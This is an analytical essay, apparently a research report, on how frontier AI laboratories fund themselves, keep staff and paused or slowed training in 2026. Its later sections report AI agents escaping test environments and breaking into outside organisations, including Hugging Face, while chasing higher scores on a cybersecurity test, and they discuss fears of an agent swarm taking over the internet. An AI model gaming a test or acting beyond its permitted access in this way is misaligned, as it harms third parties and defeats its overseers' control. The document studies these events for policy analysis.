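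The evidence that researchers were attracted by a laboratory's lead is mixed. Recruits hesitated over Meta's record, DeepMind's staff complained about Google's position, and most of the reported moves in 2026 were to the two leaders. But researchers also left Google and OpenAI for companies with no lead. A lead seems to let a laboratory pay recruits less, but it doesn't seem essential for attracting them. There is less evidence that computing power attracted researchers, since Google had plenty and still lost people.

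Anthropic's mission probably helped it keep staff before its shares became so valuable. The mission is also the most likely reason some people joined, though it did not always keep them there. Jacob Coxon, for example, joined in 2026 for the company's safety reputation, according to The State of AI, but he later resigned and then pledged to donate his shares.

### If the shares lost their value

At the end of June, Anthropic still had $23.7 billion of restricted stock units to record as a cost, over an average of about 2.1 years. That is very roughly $11 billion a year, or about $2 million for each of its 5,300 employees. If free models cut the share price by 90%, the same shares would be worth about $200,000 a year per employee. Making up the difference in cash would cost about $10 billion a year, roughly as much as Anthropic was spending on computing for training, research and internal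 use in early 2026. Anthropic would be unlikely to pay that if it had just lost its profit margin.

Options would fall even further, because they are worth nothing once the share price drops below the price at which the employee can buy. If Anthropic's shares fell 90% from the first day's close of $97.17 to about $9.70, its older options, with an average purchase price of $2.91, would still be worth something, but an option to buy at $50 would be worthless.

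Researchers might then move more often, for much less money. The employee in the earlier example would give up $1.65 million a year by leaving, instead of $16.5 million, so a rival could hire that person with an offer that would have been far too low before. OpenAI would have trouble making such an offer because its own shares would presumably have fallen too.

Meta could keep bidding for researchers without profits from selling models, because its share price depends mostly on advertising. It was giving Llama away when it made its 2025 offers. But Axios linked the bidding to investors becoming convinced that leading AI companies would earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year. If that prospect disappeared, Zuckerberg would need another reason to offer a researcher $300 million.

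## Who would pay for frontier models that earn no profit?

If frontier models earned no profit, someone would have to pay for them out of other income. Founders, investors, donors and governments have all funded AI laboratories that earned little at the time. But many of them hoped for a return, and most of the sums are small compared with what a frontier laboratory now spends.

### What the payer would have to cover

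People often measure the cost of AI by the capital spending of four American companies. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest between $720 billion and $740 billion in 2026, up from about $640 billion in their January plans. Only part of this pays for training, because the companies also use their data centres to serve cloud customers, choose advertisements and answer chatbot users.

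Anthropic's computing bill is a better guide to what a single laboratory needs. At the rate Tom's Hardware estimated for early 2026, training, research and internal use cost the company about $12 billion a year. Matching the leaders in 2027 would cost more, because this figure leaves out researchers' pay and the bill is probably growing.

### A founder's fortune

Liang founded DeepSeek in 2023 as an offshoot of High-Flyer, a hedge fund he had started with two university classmates, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026). The hedge fund paid for the research, and DeepSeek took no outside money for three years. A Chinese article translated by Sinocism (2026) summarises Liang's principle as "no fundraising, no IPO, no commercialization" (an IPO is a company's first public sale of shares).

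Liang gave up the first part of that principle in June 2026, when DeepSeek raised about 51 billion yuan (a little over $7 billion). He put in 20 billion yuan himself, the internet company Tencent 10 billion and the battery maker CATL 5 billion. Some translations of Chinese reports overstate these amounts tenfold because they mistake the Chinese unit of 100 million for a billion.

A second round followed within months. Yicai's *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？* (2026) cites reports that the round raised 105.5 billion yuan, more than twice the original target, although DeepSeek has not confirmed the amount. The two rounds would total about $23 billion.

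Liang's decision to seek outside money suggests that a hedge fund could not pay for the next stage alone. He may have had other reasons too, such as getting an outside valuation, which helps a company keep employees by showing them what their shares are worth.

His fortune also depends on AI profits more than it seems to. The Straits Times puts it at $55 billion, the largest of any founder of an AI developer. At the newspaper's $86 billion valuation of DeepSeek, his 67.4% stake would be worth about $58 billion, so nearly all of his wealth must be in the company. He could raise cash from that stake only by selling or borrowing against it, and buyers or lenders would have to believe that DeepSeek will be valuable. If free models convinced investors that no developer would ever make money, most of his fortune would disappear just when DeepSeek needed it. High-Flyer could still earn money from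 trading, but a bad year in the markets could cut off that income too.

Liang has kept control while raising outside money. *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026) reports that in the first round, every outside investor except a national AI fund had to invest through a partnership that Liang managed, and got no votes. The second round worked the same way. A company that Liang controls now owns 0.0001% of that round's partnership, but makes the decisions as its managing partner.

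Most of the industrial companies accepted these terms because they hoped to use DeepSeek's technology or work with it on products, while financial investors compared the price with the return they expected, according to STAR Market Daily's *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (2026). Some investors asked for better terms, but there was no room to negotiate. Demand was so strong that DeepSeek could turn investors away.

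They also have a way to get their money back. DeepSeek hired a chief financial officer in September and, according to reports cited by Yicai, plans to list its shares in 2027. Liang may have invested his own money mainly to pursue AGI, but little of the other investors' money seems to have been invested for that reason.

### What Liang reportedly told investors

In May 2026, Liang spent about four hours answering investors' questions online. A purported transcript began circulating on the Chinese internet in July, and Momentum Works, a firm that covers Asia's digital economy, published part of it in English.

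DeepSeek has not authenticated the transcript, and Bloomberg had not verified it when it published *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026). But unnamed people told Bloomberg that DeepSeek had suspended its second funding round partly because Liang was frustrated by reports of his comments. This suggests that the transcript reflects a real meeting, though it doesn't show that the wording is accurate.

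In the transcript, Liang puts AGI ahead of sales. He wants each model to help DeepSeek's own staff build the next one, and treats its usefulness to other people as secondary. TMTPost's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026) independently reported the same priority on 22 May, two months before the transcript appeared.

This account of his industry forecast relies more heavily on the transcript. He says "there won't be windfall profits", because there are too many developers and a competitor needs only time and money to catch up. In his view, developers that control their costs will earn a little more than the others. He says many Chinese companies are building models because they think the margins are high, and that they may stop when they find out otherwise. He expects three or four serious competitors to remain in China and thinks the United States has perhaps three.

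If the transcript is accurate, a founder who says he cares more about AGI than money expects many of his rivals to quit for lack of profit. That supports the profit view as an explanation of the rivals' behaviour. But he was also trying to sell shares, and investors would have been glad to hear that DeepSeek would soon have fewer competitors.

When an investor asked Liang whether DeepSeek resembled Bell Laboratories, he replied that DeepSeek, unlike Bell, needed to commercialise its work. He said it was a company that had to survive, and "the government won't give me a single cent". He hoped to earn a few hundred million dollars from business customers in 2026 and thought DeepSeek might be close to making a profit the following year. He said that if technical progress stopped, it could support itself by selling access to its models.

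Even $500 million in revenue, before subtracting running costs, would cover only about 4% of a research bill like Anthropic's. DeepSeek might survive on that income if it stopped trying to match the leading companies, but to keep up with them it would need investors.

A shortage of money was already affecting DeepSeek's research. Liang says in the transcript that the company could not afford as much expertly labelled training data as American laboratories, and that half of its core researchers were labelling data themselves. He later tells another investor that the main limit on this work is time, since American companies started earlier. If he is right, the new money will help DeepSeek more slowly than the amount suggests.

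### Founders who control another business

A founder who controls a profitable company can spend much more than one who relies on a personal fortune. Other shareholders may object, but they can't stop a founder who has a majority of the votes. Zuckerberg has this power at Meta because he owns nearly all of a class of shares that carry ten votes each, while ordinary shares carry one. If 13 of every 100 shares carried ten votes and a founder owned all of them, the founder would have 130 of 217 votes, or about 60%.

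ABC Color's *Meta gana 52.481 millones de dólares en nueve meses* (2026) reported that Meta is also creating a third, non-voting class of shares from January 2027. The company could use them to raise money or pay staff without reducing Zuckerberg's share of the votes.

Nearly all of Meta's revenue comes from advertising. Meta (2026) reported holding $82.5 billion in cash and securities, and its operations brought in $32.8 billion of cash in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, a research bill of $12 billion a year would take about 9% of its operating cash flow, so Meta could pay for a laboratory of Anthropic's present size without earning anything from models. If the bill doubled every year, though, it would exceed all of Meta's current operating cash flow in the fifth year.

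Zuckerberg said on the Access podcast in September 2025 that wasting a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that he saw a greater risk in moving too slowly. He argued that if superintelligence came early, a company that had held back would be badly placed for what he considered the most important technology of all.

Suppose Mark Zuckerberg thinks there is a 20% chance that superintelligence will arrive early, and that Meta will waste $200 billion preparing for it if it doesn't. The expected waste is $160 billion. Preparing is worthwhile if being late would cost Meta more than $800 billion, because a 20% chance of losing $800 billion is also an expected loss of $160 billion.

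With free models, Meta would lose less by being late, since it could download something close to the best model a few months after a rival built it. Zuckerberg should then spend less if he cared only about Meta's profits, but he might not if he also wanted Meta to be the company that built superintelligence.

Meta's spending is weak evidence of that wish because some of it already pays off. Susan Li, its chief financial officer, said in October that investments in AI were bringing in substantial extra advertising revenue. Meta could get much of that benefit from models a few months behind the frontier. The amount it spends to do better than that would be better evidence, but the company doesn't publish it.

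Zuckerberg's control of the votes doesn't guarantee Meta a supply of money, because shareholders who can't outvote him can still sell their shares or refuse to buy new ones. Meta invested $34.9 billion in the third quarter, slightly more than the cash its operations produced. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* reports that this was a first since Meta went public in 2012, and that the company plans to raise $95 billion by issuing securities.

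At the end of October, the four big American companies lost about $900 billion in market value after publishing their results. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) attributed much of the fall to worries about AI spending, which had exceeded what even these companies could fund from their own income.

Musk has similar freedom at SpaceX, which he controls. In the third quarter, $16.4 billion of the company's $19.6 billion in capital spending went to AI, according to *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (Sriram, 2026). SpaceX's total revenue was $14.6 billion, so its rockets and its satellite internet service, Starlink, could not have paid for the AI spending alone.

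But SpaceX isn't putting most of that money into a race it expects to be unprofitable. It rents computing capacity to other developers, including Anthropic and Google, and this brought in most of its $7.6 billion in AI revenue. Its own models have attracted less attention than its rivals' models. The unit made a profit in the quarter, according to Hargreaves Lansdown's *SpaceX (Q3 Results)* (2026).

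If models stopped earning a profit, the rental business could still help Musk pay for Grok, because even free models need chips to run on. But rental income might also fall, because laboratories that could no longer sell their models at a profit would rent less capacity to train new ones. Hargreaves Lansdown expects SpaceX to need more cash within six months even though rental prices are rising. A fall in those prices would make the cash harder to raise.

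### Investors in laboratories without products

Investors put billions of dollars into Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines for their researchers, when neither company had revenue. Safe Superintelligence raised $1 billion in September 2024, three months after it started, and another $2 billion in the spring of 2025 at a valuation of $32 billion. Thinking Machines raised $2 billion in July 2025 at a valuation of $12 billion, and released its first product that October.

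Venture capital firms provided much of this money. Their job is to earn a return for clients such as pension funds and universities. Nvidia invested in both laboratories and had a further reason to do so, because AI laboratories buy its chips.

A company with no revenue can still be a reasonable bet for investors who care about money. Safe Superintelligence raised $2 billion in 2025 by selling about 6.25% of the company. If it had a 5% chance of becoming worth $1 trillion and would otherwise be worth nothing, that stake would be worth about $3.1 billion on average, ignoring dilution from later rounds. The stake would then be a good investment even though the company would probably fail. If free models limited a successful laboratory's value to $100 billion, the stake would be worth only about $310 million on average, and these investors would not pay $2 billion for it.

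Investors may also hope that a larger company will buy a laboratory for its staff. Google's $2.7 billion deal with Character.AI showed that a startup's staff could be worth a lot even when the startup hadn't won the race. But buyers would offer less if they no longer expected to profit from what the staff built.

When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutskever in November 2025 how Safe Superintelligence would make money, Sutskever said the company was concentrating on research and that the answer would reveal itself. He didn't rule out making money, and his investors may have assumed that anyone who built a safe superintelligence would find a way to earn some.

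In the same interview, he argued that Safe Superintelligence, with $3 billion, was less outmatched than it seemed, because larger companies used much of their computing to serve customers. That argument applies less well to Anthropic, where Tom's Hardware estimated that training, research and internal use accounted for about 71% of the computing bill in early 2026.

These laboratories are therefore good evidence that investors will wait for profit, but little evidence that they would invest without expecting any. Some backers may have cared more about safety or being close to famous researchers, but none had to give up a return for those things, because the shares offered both.

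### Donors and governments

Donors expect no financial return, so free models would not directly reduce their reasons to give. But donors have provided far less money than investors. OpenAI's early donors provided about $133 million over five years, and Musk had concluded by 2018 that competing with Google would take billions a year.

A more recent example is the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, a nonprofit that Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen set up in 2014. It publishes its language models together with their training data and code. In August 2025, the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised it a combined $152 million over five years to build open models for scientists. That is about $30 million a year, or a quarter of 1% of a research bill the size of Anthropic's. About half of the money was from Nvidia, which sells chips and has an interest in more people training models.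 The funding pays for useful research models that are well behind the frontier.

Much larger donations are possible in principle. The foundation that controls OpenAI received a stake of about 26% in the 2025 restructuring, worth about $130 billion at the time, and Anthropic's employees have pledged some of their shares to charity. But nearly all of this wealth depends on the price of AI shares, so the foundation would have much less to give if models could never earn a profit. People who pledged Anthropic shares to fight disease also might not want the proceeds to go to an AI lab.

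Governments have more money than any of these payers. State investors provided 27% of DeepSeek's second round, according to Yicai, which would be about 28 billion yuan ($4 billion). They received shares in return, and their investment does not prove that the Chinese state would cover DeepSeek's losses. Some of the money came from state-controlled telecoms companies that may want to use DeepSeek's models. Another state investor stayed out because its rules barred it from investing through Liang's partnership, STAR Market Daily reported.

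A government that wanted to win could spend much more. If the United States gave AI the 4.4% of federal spending that NASA received at the height of Apollo, it would spend about $300 billion a year. It could cut this funding after an election, a budget crisis or a victory, as it cut NASA's. A government would probably also want a say in who could use the models, which a founder racing to keep control of AGI might not accept.

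### Leaders or followers

With a research bill of $1 billion a month as the yardstick, the sums compare as follows:

| Source of money | Amount | Research it would cover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Allen Institute grants, 2025 | $152m over five years | Under 5 days |
| Thinking Machines, July 2025 | $2bn | 2 months |
| Safe Superintelligence, 2024 and 2025 | $3bn | 3 months |
| Liang's own money in DeepSeek's first round | $3bn | 3 months |
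| DeepSeek, both rounds | $23bn | 23 months |
| Meta's operating cash flow, third quarter of 2026 | $32.8bn | 33 months |

DeepSeek's money would last about 17 months if the monthly bill doubled after the first year. The company may need less money than an American laboratory because it has built good models with fewer chips. But it also wants to expand its computing capacity, and Hargreaves Lansdown puts the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at $30 billion to $50 billion, which is more than both DeepSeek funding rounds combined.

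DeepSeek's first funding round was about 1% of the four American companies' planned capital spending for 2026, and the two rounds together were about 3%. These percentages make DeepSeek look weaker than it is, since it doesn't have to run a cloud business like Amazon's or an advertising business like Instagram's. Judging by Anthropic's research spending alone, DeepSeek has enough money to compete for a year or two, but not much longer.

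Building a model later is cheaper because chips improve and developers learn from one another. Suppose a model costs $36 billion to develop today, and the cost of matching it halves every year. A commercial laboratory that has the money can start now. A laboratory that receives $12 billion a year from a rich founder can start after about 15 months, when it has saved $15 billion, enough to cover the reduced cost.

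The second laboratory has a third of the annual funding it would need to start today, yet it is only 15 months behind. Following a leader is therefore much cheaper than being one. If profit disappeared and no commercial laboratory had $36 billion to spend, the follower's model would be the most capable in the world. The frontier would still move, but the same advance would come 15 months later. The delay could be longer, because costs might fall more slowly without a leader to copy.

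OpenAI and Anthropic would have the most trouble staying near the front, since neither owns another profitable business. Anthropic's operations produced $3.9 billion of cash in the first half of 2026, but that depended on its margin (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). After paying the commitments due within a year, it would have about $62 billion left from its end-of-September cash, enough for five years of research at the early 2026 rate if it had no other bills. But it has promised hundreds of billions of dollars more for computing in later years, and an earlier draft of its listing documents showed that it could not cancel most of its computing contracts (Dina 2026, *'We must pay Google the difference'*). Unless its suppliers agreed to new terms, it would again need money from investors, who could expect no profit.

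Google and Meta could afford to continue. Both have large advertising businesses, and Google's founders, like Zuckerberg, hold shares with extra votes. SpaceX might manage it if other companies kept renting its data centres. In China, DeepSeek could continue for a while with the money it has raised, and Tencent and Alibaba have other income to draw on. Perhaps three to five developers in the United States and China could therefore keep working near the frontier without making a profit on their models, or more if governments paid. Most would be large companies that use AI in their other products, and they could save a great deal of money by letting someone else develop each advance first.

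## Can mission, reputation and staff also slow a laboratory?

OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted the training of their most advanced models in the second half of 2026, citing safety, although they still had a commercial reason to hurry. The motives that could keep a laboratory racing without profit can therefore also slow it down, though much depends on whether its rivals slow down too.

### How each motive can reverse

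A safety mission requires a laboratory to stop if its leaders decide that continuing would make the world less safe. The saviour premium makes it hard for them to reach that conclusion. With Tan's numbers and no prize, a developer that thought it had only a 5% chance of building safe AGI would still choose to go first if it thought its rival had a 1% chance. It would stop if it no longer believed its chance was better than its rival's, or if it thought stopping would persuade the rival to stop too.

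Reputation can reward care if recruits and customers look for it. In his November essay, Amodei writes that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice it was known for. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this approach but worries that applicants may praise the practice just to fit in at Anthropic, which would lead other companies to overestimate its importance. Amodei also admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field and that the method works best for the leading company. A laboratory that wants to set an example therefore has a reason to keep racing.

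Staff can argue, refuse certain work or leave. Leaving slows a laboratory only if the people are hard to replace, and even then it may not slow the race, because those who leave can start competitors. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and created its main competitor. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence.

### The pauses of 2026

On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped a closed test environment. They had broken into at least two companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). One was Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training.

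Other laboratories had similar incidents. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and announced on 30 July that Claude had broken into three organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Meta and Google later disclosed break-ins by their own models. This probably weakened the reputational penalty, because customers who wanted a laboratory with a clean record had few to choose from.

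| Announced | Laboratory | What it held back | Reason given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July and August | OpenAI | Some training for two weeks, and its largest planned run until 28 August | The Hugging Face breach |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Riskier training environments for several weeks, and some new product features | Claude's unauthorised actions |
| Late September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Safety and security work after further incidents |
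| 28 September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Unauthorised behaviour in tests |
| 30 November | Anthropic | First stage of training its next model, from November to January | A higher safety standard, with no incident |

The dates for OpenAI's first pause come from its September post *Path to Astra*. The environments that Anthropic paused are simulated tasks in which a model practises and receives rewards for success. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and that their teams had to meet security criteria before the engineers could return. These engineers were roughly 3% of Anthropic's staff.

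In November, Anthropic began moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, including some senior technical leaders. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

Neither company stopped altogether. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than a week after it resumed its largest run. Five days later it revealed that a stronger, unreleased model had produced a proof of one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, had compared the August lull to the caution period in a motor race, when everyone slows down and nobody may overtake, but noted that the laboratories had no such formal agreement.

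### Whether rivals would follow

On 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) that no laboratory understood how to align and monitor its models well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He expected voluntary slowdowns to become common until laboratories had shared safety standards. He also wrote that OpenAI was directing its research towards AI that improves AI because this was the only way to stay at the frontier, although he did not think speeding up was the right choice for researchers collectively, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

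Amodei published the first of his two essays on pacing six days later. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about dangerous behaviour from such weak models. He changed his mind because AI was now speeding up its own development and the Hugging Face agents had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He thought a more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. He believed slowing down could greatly reduce the danger if it gave researchers an extra year or two for alignment work.

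His plan had three steps:

- Outside evaluators would work inside each laboratory, with access like an employee's.
- Laboratories in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
- Democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its rivals did. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Musk and Hassabis also supported the plan. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

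Altman and Musk had agreed to less than this suggests. Altman matched the pledge on evaluators, which doesn't require anyone to slow down. A day earlier, he had told staff that OpenAI was open to slowing down alongside other leading laboratories, according to Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026). Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Musk thought research was unlikely to slow but companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding a model loses its developer sales, but the developer can still use it to build the next one.

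Zuckerberg disagreed on 15 September, implying that the industry didn't need a general slowdown and noting that Meta had already delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. He was defending each company's right to decide for itself. That position is reasonable if companies bear the consequences of their own mistakes, but weaker if one company's AI can damage everyone else.

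A laboratory loses much more by pausing if its rivals keep going. Mathur reports Amodei's view that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. A leader that is three months ahead would lose nearly half of its lead by pausing for six weeks, but would keep all of it if the second laboratory paused for the same six weeks.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's version of the dilemma can also show how quickly evaluators would have to detect cheating. The following extension is not theirs. Suppose two laboratories agree to hold back and face the same choice every month. Each gets 3 a month while both comply. A laboratory that cheats gets 4 a month until the other finds out, and then both race and get 2. If δ is the chance that the contest is still open a month later and k is the number of months before the cheating comes to light, complying is at least as good as cheating when:

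δᵏ ≥ 1/2

If δ is 90%, the agreement holds even if cheating goes undetected for up to six months. If AGI seems so close that δ is only 70%, the agreement holds only if the other laboratory detects cheating within one month. Agreements therefore become harder to sustain as AGI seems closer, and evaluators already inside a laboratory become more useful.

Zvi finds that the laboratories have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. Competitors also risk breaking the law if they agree to limit progress. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei acknowledging that some forms of coordination would need government support.

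US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September, "We can't pause", arguing that China wouldn't. Trump also rejected a slowdown. The laboratories signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, but Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reported in early December that there were still no new laws and no real enforcement.

By then the laboratories were asking for stronger limits. On 30 November, Amodei proposed that the government have the power to block training, and that laboratories wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. If a laboratory produced a new generation every four months, this wait would cut its output from three generations a year to about two.

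On the same day, Altman and Brockman called for limits on how far AI could surpass people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they complained that they had to make safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories applied similar standards. OpenAI began publishing its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, as a step towards shared thresholds. Publishing these scores could make an agreement easier to check, but it also lets competitors rank their models against OpenAI's. A 2013 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman implies that teams may take more risks when they know how capable their rivals are.

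### Promises to stop

The most generous promise is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which commits OpenAI to helping a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before it does. The charter leaves the details to individual agreements, but suggests a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

OpenAI has never announced that another project meets these conditions. Anthropic was the obvious candidate in 2026, but OpenAI could argue that it was at least as close to AGI. OpenAI also decides whether another company shares its values. The promise will never apply when two laboratories are equally close to AGI, although it would be most useful in a close race. Altman and Brockman wrote in November that AI developers "must continue to compete commercially", which is hard to reconcile with helping a rival finish first.

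Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, committed the company to pausing if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. A new version took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that under it, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A pause therefore now also depends on Anthropic's position relative to its competitors.

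In June, an Anthropic report added a condition. The company would pause if its rivals at the frontier verifiably did so too, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. Amodei's promise in November did not mention rivals. He wrote that he believed AI could be built safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Zvi saw no explanation of how Anthropic would find out it was wrong.

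| Promise | Condition | Use by early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | A safety-conscious project with similar values is close to AGI first | None announced |
| Anthropic's policy, 2023 | Safeguards are inadequate | No pause announced before Anthropic changed it |
| Anthropic's policy, February 2026 | Inadequate safeguards and a significant lead | None announced |
| Anthropic's report, June 2026 | Frontier rivals verifiably pause too | Condition not met |
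| Amodei, November 2026 | Anthropic decides that safe AI is impossible | Amodei still thought it possible |

Anthropic's six-week delay in November didn't depend on any of these promises. The company had no verified agreement with its rivals and presented the delay as its own choice, so it acted slightly more cautiously than its commitments required. A critic could answer that a voluntary delay is easier to abandon than a binding rule, so the change in February still matters.

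### What staff have achieved

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter published on 28 July, lists 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies. By the next day it had more than 1,200 signatures (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Pachocki and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, both signed it.

The signatories wrote that every company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of pacing AI development. They neither threatened to leave nor asked their employers to slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter within hours, which was easy because it required nothing immediate of them. In its statement, quoted in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, OpenAI said only that AI development might one day speed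 up so much that the world would need to pace it.

Some people in the industry saw the summer's pauses as a direct result of the letter, according to Fortune (2026). The breach at Hugging Face is a better explanation for OpenAI's pause, since it came first and Altman gave it as the reason. The letter may still have made the pause easier to sustain, because OpenAI's leaders knew many of their researchers would approve.

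Staff demanded more of their employers in another letter in 2026. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly a thousand people at the two companies urged them to resist military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI. The Pentagon had just named Anthropic a supply chain risk for refusing to let its technology be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to take over the arrangement that Anthropic had rejected, so their staff were asking them to turn down business.

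The clearest case of researchers helping to stop a laboratory's plans is OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU reports that the company halted the model's release because its researchers had raised safety concerns. Those researchers had more influence than most signatories because they had evidence about a particular model, and executives who ignored that evidence would have been responsible for the result.

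Resigning in protest had a less direct effect. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic on 8 September and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with him about the danger and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. He stayed and said he believed Anthropic was trying its best. The number of resignations is therefore a poor measure of how many employees are worried.

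Amodei published his first essay four days after Coxon resigned, but didn't give the resignation as one of his reasons. The resignation may have affected the essay's timing and made the public more receptive to it. Ya Libnan reported that, in late November, many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic thought their most powerful internal models were no longer safe to release, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. Amodei confirmed part of this account in his second essay, which announced the delay.

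Staff can also prevent a board from restraining a laboratory. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. He was back within five days, and most of the directors left.

Employees had a strong financial reason to sign. Investors were about to buy staff shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, roughly three times its value earlier that year, but employees could expect that price only if the company held together. Microsoft had also offered the staff jobs, so they could threaten to leave without much fear of unemployment.

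Loyalty and mission probably mattered too. Many employees had worked closely with Altman, and the letter accused the board of undermining the company's mission. The board had reportedly told OpenAI's leaders that destroying the company could be consistent with that mission. Sutskever had voted to dismiss Altman but signed the letter once the company seemed likely to collapse, so personal loyalty is an unlikely reason for his signature.

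The share sale best explains why nearly everyone signed, because it gave people who disagreed about Altman or the mission a common interest. But no one can tell how many would have signed without it. The revolt showed that directors with the legal power to stop a laboratory may be unable to use it if the staff can leave together and a rich company is willing to hire them. It was not a rejection of caution, because the board never said it had dismissed Altman over safety.

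### Conviction, law or advantage

Legal exposure could explain most of the pauses in 2026. A company that continued the same training after its agents had broken into someone else's systems would find it harder to defend itself in court if it happened again. Four of the five measures in the table followed incidents or bad test results, which fits both legal caution and sincere concern.

Two pieces of evidence suggest that Anthropic was motivated by concern about safety. Amodei says that no incident preceded the November delay. He also argued, in a passage that Zvi quotes, that AI laws should not weaken companies' existing liability for harm, and that obeying those laws should not protect a company from being sued. An executive who worried mainly about lawsuits would be unlikely to ask for that.

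Fear of regulation was a more plausible explanation in August, when the White House planned to vet frontier models before their wide release. By November, Washington had shown little interest in binding rules, but Anthropic slowed down further and called for stricter ones. OpenAI's record is more mixed. The New York legislator Alex Bores wrote on X that technology companies have long said one thing while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. According to Axios, he pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. OpenAI may want regulation but prefer to shape the rules itself.

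David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's proposals "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argued that large laboratories could absorb the fixed costs but small developers couldn't. If compliance cost $100 million a year, it would take about 0.1% of Anthropic's annualised revenue, but 20% of the revenue of a company that makes $500 million in sales. The objection would be much weaker if the rules applied only to the most capable models.

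The leading companies would also benefit from a law that preserved their lead. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI already dominate the frontier and that others will struggle to catch up. Zuckerberg's dissent fits this explanation, since Meta is behind, but Musk's and Hassabis's support fits it less well. A pause by one company is even harder to explain this way, because it gives the companies behind it time to catch up.

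Caution can also be good publicity. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, Anthropic's safety narrative reinforces its market position. Alberto mentions the view that Amodei's first essay, published two months before the company's listing, was marketing for it. But Anthropic announced its training delay 11 days after raising $81 billion, too late to help sell those shares.

According to *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026), OpenAI postponed its own listing beyond 2026 while it continued its safety work. That counts against the marketing explanation, although OpenAI had other reasons to wait, since its losses exceeded its revenue and it was missing its targets.

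A laboratory's losses from a pause are better evidence of its conviction than its statements about the pause. Altman and Brockman wrote that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI's annualised revenue was no higher at the end of November than two months earlier, as one would expect if holding back GPT-6.1 Astra had lost it customers. But Anthropic's better models or OpenAI's price cuts could have had the same effect, and caution is a more flattering explanation for weak sales.

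Anthropic's delay may have cost less than it appeared. The company was short of computing capacity, so it could have used the chips the delay freed to serve paying customers or run other research. Six weeks of all its training, research and internal computing would have cost about $1.4 billion at the early 2026 rate, and the delay affected only part of that work. Waiting was also easier after OpenAI had shelved a model.

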